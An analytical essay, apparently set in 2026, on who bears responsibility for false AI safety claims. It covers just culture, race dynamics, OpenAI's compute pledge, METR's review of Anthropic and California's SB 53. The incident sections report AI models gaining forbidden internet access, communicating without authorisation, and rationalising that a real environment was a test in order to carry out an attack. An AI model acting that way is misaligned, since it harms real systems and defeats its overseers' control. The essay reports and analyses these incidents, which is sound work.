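Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, expected better-led hospital teams to make fewer mistakes. For "Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done" (1996), she studied eight nursing units in two hospitals. Over about six months, investigators collected data on medication errors from patients' charts and from staff, while Edmondson surveyed the units about leadership and teamwork. The rate of detected errors ranged from roughly 2 to 24 per 1,000 patient-days and was higher in the units with better leadership.

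Edmondson suspected that the well-led units were more willing to talk about their errors. A research assistant who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey results then observed the units and interviewed their staff. The assistant's ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by detected errors.

Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew the true error rates, so some of the open units may really have made more mistakes. But the study shows how a count can mislead. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors per 1,000 patient-days and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 10%. The records show 16 errors in the safer unit and 4 in the more dangerous one. An administrator who punished the unit with the higher count would punish the wrong people and teach both units to report less.

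Aviation has tried this on a much larger scale. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a ridge in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected the reports and removed the names.

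In return, the FAA will not penalise pilots for an accidental violation if they report it within ten days and have a clean recent record. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. The system has received about two million reports. Denmark adopted a similar policy for air traffic control in 2001, and according to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900.

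These figures are good evidence that people report more when they feel safe. It is harder to say how many crashes the reports have prevented, because aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment improved over the same decades.

### Claims that people draft and approve

A company's safety claim usually goes through several drafts before an official approves it. The company therefore has more chances to catch an error than a nurse who picks up the wrong vial in a second, and less excuse for missing it. A company may also gain customers by overstating its safety, whereas a pilot who makes a mistake may die in the crash.

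A false claim can come from a faulty procedure. Suppose one test result in ten makes a model look more dangerous than it is, and another one in ten makes it look safer. Staff investigate alarming results closely and correct 80% of the wrong ones, but they correct only 20% of the wrong reassuring ones. For every 100 tests, two falsely alarming results and eight falsely reassuring ones remain. The system card will therefore make the model look safer than it is, although nobody lied. Checking reassuring results as carefully as alarming ones would help more than dismissing the card's author, which would leave the procedure unchanged.

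Just culture therefore applies to some of the people behind a claim. A company could copy the ten-day rule and promise not to punish an employee who promptly reports an error in a system card, even if she made the error herself. It would have no reason to protect an executive who approved a sentence he knew was false. People who have got used to publishing without checking, because nothing bad has happened yet, fall in between. Marx would coach them, but once someone has warned them, the habit becomes hard to distinguish from recklessness.

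### Whether the race is an excuse

All the leading AI companies share one latent condition, the fear that a rival will overtake them. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young wrote about harms that arise from shared conditions like this in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat when a developer buys the building, and who faces homelessness because she cannot afford a deposit on another home within reach of her job. The landlords and agents she deals with obey the law, and some are kind to her. Young called this a structural injustice, because many people's ordinary and mostly acceptable actions combine to put people like Sandy at risk.

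Young thought that blame suits cases where we can separate the wrongdoers from everyone else. For structural injustice, she proposed a forward-looking responsibility. Everyone who contributes to the process shares a duty to work with others to change it, whether or not they have done anything wrong. The duty is greater for people who have more power over the process or benefit more from it, and for those who can already act together. In the AI race, executives and legislators have much of the power, shareholders and well-paid staff benefit, and the employees who signed July's letter on pacing have shown they can organise.

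In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum objected that forward-looking responsibility cannot stay free of blame for long. Someone who has a duty to help change an unjust structure and does nothing for years has failed in that duty, and others may fairly blame her for it. This seems right, and it brings Young's view close to Soares's demand that AI executives change their circumstances.

The AI race also differs from Young's housing market because it has only a handful of leading companies, and their chief executives can call one another. That makes it easier to ask what each company would do if the others held back. In a simple game, each of two companies can be careful or rush, and the table shows one company's payoff.

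| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Company rushes | 4 | 1 |

With these numbers, the company does better by rushing whether its rival rushes or is careful, so it can't truthfully say that it rushes only because its rival does. If the payoff when both are careful rises from 3 to 5, the company prefers to be careful as long as it can trust its rival to be careful too. If it still rushes in that case, it does so because it fears its rival will.

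In both versions, the companies do better if both are careful than if both rush. A company that defends itself by pointing to the race should therefore want enforceable limits on everyone. Anthropic supported such limits in its post of 31 August, writing that the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible. But Nathan Calvin complained that the company's draft bill made it very hard for the government to block dangerous models, which counts against the company.

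*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which several teams can get ahead by skimping on safety. The danger tends to grow as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. Openness about safeguards may therefore help in a race, even though openness about capabilities tends to increase the danger.

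Competition puts pressure on every decision an AI company makes, but it doesn't force all of them. Anthropic wrote that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the tasks on which models practise, faster than it could vet them. Human reviewers dismissed some of its automated warnings as false positives. Competition may well have contributed to this, but in April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. After the summer's security incidents, it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that the company had also paused some training and was still holding back its largest planned run, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

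Both companies stayed in the race, so they evidently had some room to slow down. They may have had less before the incidents, because pausing is easier when a rival is pausing too and the public expects it. Competition is the weakest excuse when a company fails to use precautions it already has. OpenAI had been monitoring many of its training runs by reading models' written reasoning, but it had not done this for the tests that went wrong. It estimated that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It is hard to believe that competition prevented OpenAI from using a monitor it had already built.

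### How the companies explained the 2026 incidents

Between late July and early September, OpenAI and Anthropic published several explanations of their security incidents.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) attributes the incidents mainly to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access when it did. The company judged the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that surrounds a model). It cited "a blameless postmortem culture" and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This was generous to Irregular, but Anthropic was also fairly lenient in judging its own models.

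Casar then led dozens of members of Congress in asking both companies for more information (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). In the letter to Anthropic, which his office published, the members asked about "any potential negligence" and called for an investigation into the company's "culpability". Mowshowitz records that Calvin accused Anthropic of walking back a letter, apparently its reply of 24 August.

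| Document | What the company held responsible | Which people it mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | Mainly the misconfigured tests | Itself and Irregular |
| Anthropic's letter to Congress, 24 August | The misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals" | Nobody, in the passage Calvin quoted |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Misaligned models, missing safeguards and weak escalation of warnings | An unnamed team and unnamed leaders |
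| Anthropic, 31 August | Poor operational security, and two alignment failures in the models | Unnamed reviewers of training environments |
| Anthropic, 9 September | Biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, alongside the misconfiguration | Itself and an unnamed evaluation partner |

In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation after concluding that Claude tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and was willing to do harm to finish a task. The company reran the most worrying case with clearer signs that the environment was real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them, and that it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly.

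Anthropic still thought that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed. On its final account, the misconfiguration and the models' behaviour both contributed, as Reason would expect. The letter's mistake was the phrase "rather than", which made the two causes look like alternatives. The letter itself contained some evidence against that reading, in a passage Casar quoted in his reply. There Anthropic acknowledged that one model had correctly seen that its action would be an attack if its environment were real, and had then convinced itself that the environment was not real.

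Reason and Dekker mostly warned against blaming the person closest to an accident, because this lets the organisation avoid responsibility. But blaming the surrounding conditions can be just as self-serving. In Anthropic's case, the closest equivalent to that person was its own product, so it was more comfortable for the company to blame the conditions. A company can seal a test environment in a few weeks, but a flaw in the model's judgement may affect everything the company sells.

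Developers can't discipline a reckless model as a manager would a reckless employee. They can only retrain or withdraw it, so responsibility still falls to the people who trained and tested it. Anthropic acknowledged that its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and that it could not find a single root cause.

OpenAI was more specific about its own organisation. In late May, a team had noticed unauthorised communication between AI agents and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The company promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run.

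The system approach recommends these changes, and OpenAI could make them without naming anyone. But its summary doesn't explain why the May observation went no further. Somebody may have made an honest misjudgment, staff may have got used to ignoring such observations, or a manager may have understood the danger and carried on. OpenAI could tell the public which of these it believes happened and still protect the people involved.

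Casar similarly asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs of the tests and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". If nobody had that job, the answer would identify a latent condition the company can fix, even though the question may sound like a search for someone to blame.

The letter to Congress should be examined the same way. Whoever wrote it may have relied on the July post while the alignment investigation was still under way. If so, Anthropic needs a rule that its investigators must review such letters before they go out. A new rule would not be enough if someone knew that the investigators' view was changing and kept the older account anyway, but no public evidence shows that anyone did.

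### Systems have designers

The main objection to fixing the system instead of assigning blame is that somebody builds the system. Slabe (2026) makes this objection in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* using the myth of Icarus, who flew too close to the sun on wings of feathers and wax. His father, Daedalus, made the wings and knew that heat melts wax, though people usually tell the story as a warning about Icarus. Similarly, executives choose how many people check a test environment and how soon a model must be ready.

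Slabe would make it a crime for a company to fail to prevent serious harm by its AI system, including a system it uses only internally. The company could defend itself by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. Prosecutors would not need to find a guilty individual, and the trial would publicly examine the company's safeguards.

Reason could accept much of this, since latent conditions often begin with decisions by designers and managers. But designers also work under pressure and with limited knowledge, and they have as much incentive as nurses to hide their mistakes if they expect punishment. That matters because much of what the public knows about these incidents came from voluntary disclosure. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI had published, and it urged other companies to search theirs. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who found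 that new state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face incident. If companies had expected prosecution, they might have searched less thoroughly.

The FAA protects people who report their mistakes, but not from the consequences of a crash. A law on AI could strike a similar compromise by treating a prompt and full report as evidence that the company took reasonable care, but not as a complete defence. It could also take account of what the industry already knew. Before July 2026, a company might have left a test environment unmonitored through honest error. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published detailed warnings about this, so an executive would now have a much weaker excuse for doing it.

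## Who is speaking when a safety claim is made, and whose word is evidence

To hold anyone responsible for a false safety claim, a critic first has to decide whose claim it was. People who would hold the company responsible tend to treat whatever its employees write as the company's statement, while those who would rather question individuals attribute it to the person who wrote it. Evan Hubinger's "we" in September could be read either way. Who made a claim also affects how far to believe it, because a press office, a chief executive and a researcher who has just resigned know different things and have different reasons to slant what they say.

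### How a company speaks through a person

In "Proxy Agency in Collective Action" (2014), the philosopher Kirk Ludwig asked how a group can announce something when only one person speaks. He used the term proxy agency for cases in which one person's act counts as the act of another person or a group. A spokesperson can do this for a company by holding a role that, like money, exists only because people accept it. The company's members accept, usually by going along with its rules, that what she says in that role counts as the company's announcement, and her audience understands this too. All the members therefore contribute to the announcement, even those who are asleep when she makes it. Ludwig did not think this required a group mind, so Velasquez could accept it and still deny that companies are morally responsible for anything.

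In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), Jennifer Lackey described two ways a group can assert something. Its members can coordinate what they each say, as the signatories of a joint letter do. Or a spokesperson can speak as the group's representative on a subject it has authorised her to address. In the second case, Lackey argued, the assertion belongs to the group and not to the spokesperson, who may privately doubt it.

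The evaluation group METR had estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, answered a British parliamentary committee's questions in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*: "We broadly agree with the report's conclusions." White was speaking for the company, so White's own opinion of METR's statistics is not relevant. Liam Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, wrote back the same day that Anthropic "has stated that it broadly agrees".

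Lackey held that a group lies when it states something it believes to be false and intends to deceive. Roughly, she thought a group believes something only if enough of the members with authority over the question believe it, on grounds that fit together. She rejected the idea that a group believes whatever it formally adopts. Suppose the directors of a tobacco company all know that smoking is dangerous, but jointly adopt the position that it is safe and announce it. If adopting a position were enough for belief, the company would be sincere, and any company could avoid lying by passing a resolution first.

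Lackey and French would disagree about the release board that announced a model was "safe to release" when two of its three members thought otherwise. French would treat the announcement as the company's judgement because it came out of the proper procedure. Lackey would say the company did not believe the announcement, and the review process could not make it sincere. It would still not be a lie unless it was meant to deceive.

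### Four tests for attributing a claim

Ludwig's and Lackey's accounts are most helpful when everybody knows who the spokesperson is. People often don't know who speaks for an AI company, but four questions can help. Did the company authorise the speaker or approve the text? Did the speaker have access to the facts? Could a sensible audience rely on the statement as the company's word? Who has the power to correct the statement or, if it is a promise, to carry it out?

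Authority and reliance mostly settle whose claim it is. Access and power help to identify who should explain it if it fails.

| | Authority to speak | Access to the facts | Reasonable reliance | Power to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned system card | The company approved it | The company's testers have it | Strong, since readers have little else | The company |
| Chief executive's personal essay | Can commit the company | Broad, but often second-hand | Strong for decisions, weaker for opinions | The company for decisions, the author for opinions |
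| Staff post marked "speaking only for myself" | None | Sometimes excellent, usually narrow | On the author, not the company | The author |

The system card is easy to attribute. It is the company's claim even though nobody signed it. The missing signature only makes it harder to find out who inside the company knew that a sentence was false.

A chief executive's essay can mix company statements with personal opinion, so each sentence has to be judged separately. Dario Amodei publishes his on a personal website, but when he writes that Anthropic has delayed a training run, he is reporting a decision that only the company could make. White's letter confirmed this by referring the committee to "Mr Amodei's essay" for the voluntary steps Anthropic was taking. Amodei's view that AI will probably go well if people make good choices is a personal one. Even so, the company should say if it plans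 on a different assumption, since readers will expect it to act on its chief executive's forecasts.

Disclaimers work best when they describe the author's access as well as her authority. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discussed the METR study although she works at METR herself. She began by saying that she had not worked on it or seen the unredacted version, and that her opinions were her own. Kwa (2026), also of METR, warned readers of a note on Anthropic's coding speed that some colleagues disagreed with it and that Claude, but no second person, had checked the mathematics. Readers can still lose the warning at second hand. When Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Cotra in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he gave her name and employer but not her disclaimer. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build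 better AI systems.)

A disclaimer also counts for less when the subject is the speaker's own job. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, helps approve its risk reports. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) cites an Associated Press report of his post on X saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. If he had added that he spoke only for himself, readers could still reasonably have taken the post as a guide to how the company would judge the matter.

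### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, which would try to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Two people signed the announcement and were to run the team together: Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then chief scientist and a board member, and Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment work. They wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the computing power "we've secured to date" to the effort.

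People in and around OpenAI generally understood this to mean that the new team would get the compute. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never got it and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left too, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

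That summer a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. The company answered that it was still doing so, and that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" over several years, not just to one team. Altman said much the same in public.

The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI. In one sentence OpenAI introduced the team and the compute together, but in another it spread the compute over four years and said many teams would probably contribute. However, it said in that same sentence that the compute was for solving superintelligence alignment. The letter to the senators referred to AI safety in general, which could include stopping people from misusing ChatGPT, and nothing in the original announcement suggested that such work would count.

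Meyer (2026), in *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, cites later reporting by the New Yorker that OpenAI allocated only 1% to 2% of its compute. The magazine also quoted Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, as saying that 20% had "never been realistic". Meyer, a former chief technologist at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, writes that the pledge "appears to be flat-out false" and that OpenAI made it while raising money from investors.

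The two percentages may refer to different totals. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and will have used 1,000 by July 2027, when the four years end. Keeping the pledge in full would take 20 units, or 2% of the compute used. A share of 1% to 2% of that total could then be half to all of what OpenAI promised. But if the reported share is of the original 100 units, OpenAI provided at most a tenth of the 20. Meyer does not say which total the figure refers to, and OpenAI could settle this by publishing both amounts.

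Whichever figure is right, the promise was OpenAI's. Only the company had secured any compute, its chief scientist announced the pledge on its website, and researchers deciding whether to join the team had good reason to rely on it. If Fortune is right that others refused the team's requests, Sutskever and Leike could announce the pledge but could not carry it out alone. So if the reporting is accurate, OpenAI broke the promise as its staff understood it, and the executives who allocated compute have the most to explain. Leike seems the least to blame, since he complained publicly when the compute did not come, though a critic could fairly ask what assurances he had before he signed.

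OpenAI interprets the promise as giving it until July 2027 to deliver. Even if that is right, OpenAI is still at fault for letting its staff believe something else for a year while the pledge helped its reputation.

Murati's remark raises the possibility that the pledge was insincere from the start. If the people in charge of compute already thought in July 2023 that 20% was unrealistic, then on Lackey's account OpenAI may have announced a plan it did not believe in, even though both signatories believed in it. But Murati may have been judging with hindsight, and one quoted phrase isn't enough to show what the leadership thought at the time.

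### What Coxon's resignation is evidence of

Outsiders who can't check a claim can ask what the speaker gave up by making it. A costly signal is an act that people would be unlikely to take unless they held the belief, because of what they would lose. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a good example. According to Axios, employees must stay six months before any of their equity vests, and he left after four. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thought Coxon had probably given up millions of dollars. Axios pointed out that researchers who had earlier left Google over safety had worked there for years, so their shares had presumably vested.

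Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity because it came two months before the equity vested. Suppose that 5% of researchers who sincerely fear catastrophe would resign just before their equity vested, but only 0.5% of those who mainly want attention would. A sincere researcher is then ten times as likely to leave early, so a listener who began evenly split should end up about 91% confident that Coxon is sincere. If Coxon had waited for the equity to vest, the figures might have been 10% and 5%, and the listener should be only 67% confident.

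All of this is evidence of what Coxon believes. But people also make large sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, so the value of his warning as evidence of the danger depends on what he could see. He had worked at two leading companies, though only briefly at Anthropic, and he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals. That admission weakens his case against Anthropic, which is a reason to trust the rest of what he said.

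He also still owns equity in OpenAI. Accusing the company of gambling with people's lives would probably not raise the value of that equity, unless warnings about AI work as advertising for it.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many people think AI companies' safety warnings are self-serving. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, analysts and former government evaluators said the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described three stronger versions of the charge and called all of them "clearly false". Some critics say the companies are boasting, since an AI that could kill everyone could surely handle office work. Others say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as plagiarism.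 The most popular version is that the companies want rules that only a few large firms could satisfy.

His first argument was that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of modern AI, now spend their time warning about these risks. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he is not worried, although he would also have a reason to give warnings if they were good for business.

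Alexander also argued that the leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, four years before he co-founded Anthropic, he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI and told an interviewer that he hoped competing organisations could be made to cooperate on safety.

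Finally, Alexander thought that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". This view has some merit, because a company that says its product may kill people gives governments a reason to restrict it and customers and investors a reason to stay away.

These arguments are convincing against the claim that the leaders invented the danger. They are weaker against the milder charge in the Associated Press story, because people who sincerely fear AI can still choose when to warn about it and ask for rules that suit them. A company also risks fairly little by issuing a general warning about the whole industry, and has more to lose by admitting a fault in its own model or supporting a law that would soon bind it.

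Anyone who discounts a company's warnings as self-serving should be at least as suspicious of its reassurances, because it gains more obviously from saying its current models are safe enough than from saying future ones might not be.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains many reassurances, along with admissions that the company did not have to make. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful for the admissions and thought somewhat better of the company, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Checking that presumption requires an outsider who can see what the company left out. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment of whether Claude is misaligned, but a reader who doubts the model has little reason to be reassured by its opinion.

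METR had already shown that such reviews can have an effect. After examining part of the February risk report, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR published three more documents in the autumn and had much better access for some than for others.

For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have blocked their review or cut any part of it, but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. Reviewers with this much access can judge whether an argument follows from the evidence a company presents, but they can't tell whether the company has presented all of it.

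METR had far more access when it studied how fast Anthropic's research was moving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but, Brinsa notes, did not ask to try the models themselves.

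METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a combined benchmark had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

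METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed what it had seen but could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

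METR's judgement deserves a fair amount of weight. It took no payment from Anthropic, and it criticised the redactions while admitting that it might lose future access by doing so. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had checked that member's work. But the team was not unanimous, and METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Publishing it might therefore add to the disagreement instead of resolving it.

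Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Such a check could show whether a company is keeping a promise like OpenAI's.

The staff's own impressions were a poor substitute for this data. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Cotra showed that it need not conflict with a doubling of overall progress. If the rate at which researchers find improvements is the square root of their labour multiplied by the computing power they have for experiments, then tripling that rate with computing power fixed takes nine times as much labour. Under assumptions like these, and because the easier discoveries come first, she estimated that researchers would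 now need to be about ten times faster to double the overall pace. Employees may have answered honestly about their own work, but it would be badly wrong to take "12 times faster" as a description of the company's overall progress.

### Just under two

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this for investors. The figure matters because the company's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic reaches this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is plausibly the reason.

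The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. Brinsa writes that its central estimate was slightly below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence may have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was to two, the number that mattered.

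In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the report's main conclusion that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR disagreed about the warning sign, and thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then.

Anthropic's statements to investors changed within days. At the start of November, it wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published on 5 November, and the next day Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests that METR's work played a part, though Anthropic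 was also updating the filing for its share sale.

The amendment conceded the threshold, but not that METR was right about the present. That distinction is defensible. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to only 1.8 times the old rate. That is enough only if the policy requires AI to explain most of the doubling rather than all of it. METR also compared the recent pace with a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. An investor could not have learned any of this from the statement "not yet by a factor of 2".

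In a letter of 4 December, White went a little further than the filing and broadly agreed with METR. White refused to give Byrne's committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne answered that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the evidence, but not to keep it from a committee that could read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz had already backed a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the same material. A confidential copy would not let the public check METR's conclusions, but it would give the evidence to readers who do not depend on Anthropic's goodwill for future access.

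## Where the law places responsibility for false safety claims

Courts and regulators can demand answers that a company would rather not give, but only about claims covered by law and only from people the law applies to. In the United States, liability for a false safety claim falls mostly on the company. The main exception is securities law, under which executives and directors can be personally liable for what their company tells people who buy its shares.

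### California's frontier AI law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, makes some safety claims legally binding. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

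The company chooses what its framework promises and can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California could therefore fine a company for breaking a promise to pause, but not for openly withdrawing the promise first, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. In the invented case of the communications officer who never asked the evaluators whether his sentence was true, the company might show good faith but would struggle to show that publishing the sentence was reasonable. The exemption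 covers only statements, so a company that breaks its framework after honestly misreading it can still face a fine.

California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only large developers pay it, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. An executive, director or employee who makes a false safety claim on the company's behalf faces no penalty under SB 53, even for a deliberate lie. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 20 proven violations at the maximum penalty would cost about three and a half hours of revenue. By Coffee's reasoning, fines of that size would deter very little.

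Legislators had considered stronger versions of the law. An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The governor vetoed an earlier bill in 2024. One draft of that bill, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying, so an officer who knowingly signed a false certificate would have personally committed a crime.

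SB 53 does more for staff who want to report a problem. Its main protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. They can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. The safety evaluator who kept quiet about the system card could have used this protection, but it would not have covered her for telling a reporter.

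Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company, and must share the reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom a report accuses. SB 53 sets no penalty for a director who ignores the reports, but they create a dated record of what the leaders knew, which could matter in another court. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) makes this point about a similar duty in Connecticut. If a catastrophe lowered the share price, investors could use the reports to argue that the company knew its public account of the risk was false.

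### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman had said that the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

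OpenAI answered that it was "confident" it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for autonomous tasks. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

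If the Midas Project's reading is correct, the good-faith exception might still protect OpenAI's statement that it had complied, but it would not excuse the release. A company that writes its own rules can benefit from writing them unclearly. In contract disputes, courts often read an unclear term against whoever drafted it, but SB 53 does not require them to read safety frameworks that way.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes further allegations that the Midas Project made in September. In May OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the law, in which it said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The system cards for its next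 three major releases, ending with GPT-6 Astra, listed no tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied with the law, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

These later allegations are easier to check, since anyone can open a system card and look for a tier. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its assessments under its framework and their results, so a court might still find that OpenAI published too little. By then OpenAI was also asking for a stricter law, though it had originally opposed SB 53, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

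### Suits under older laws

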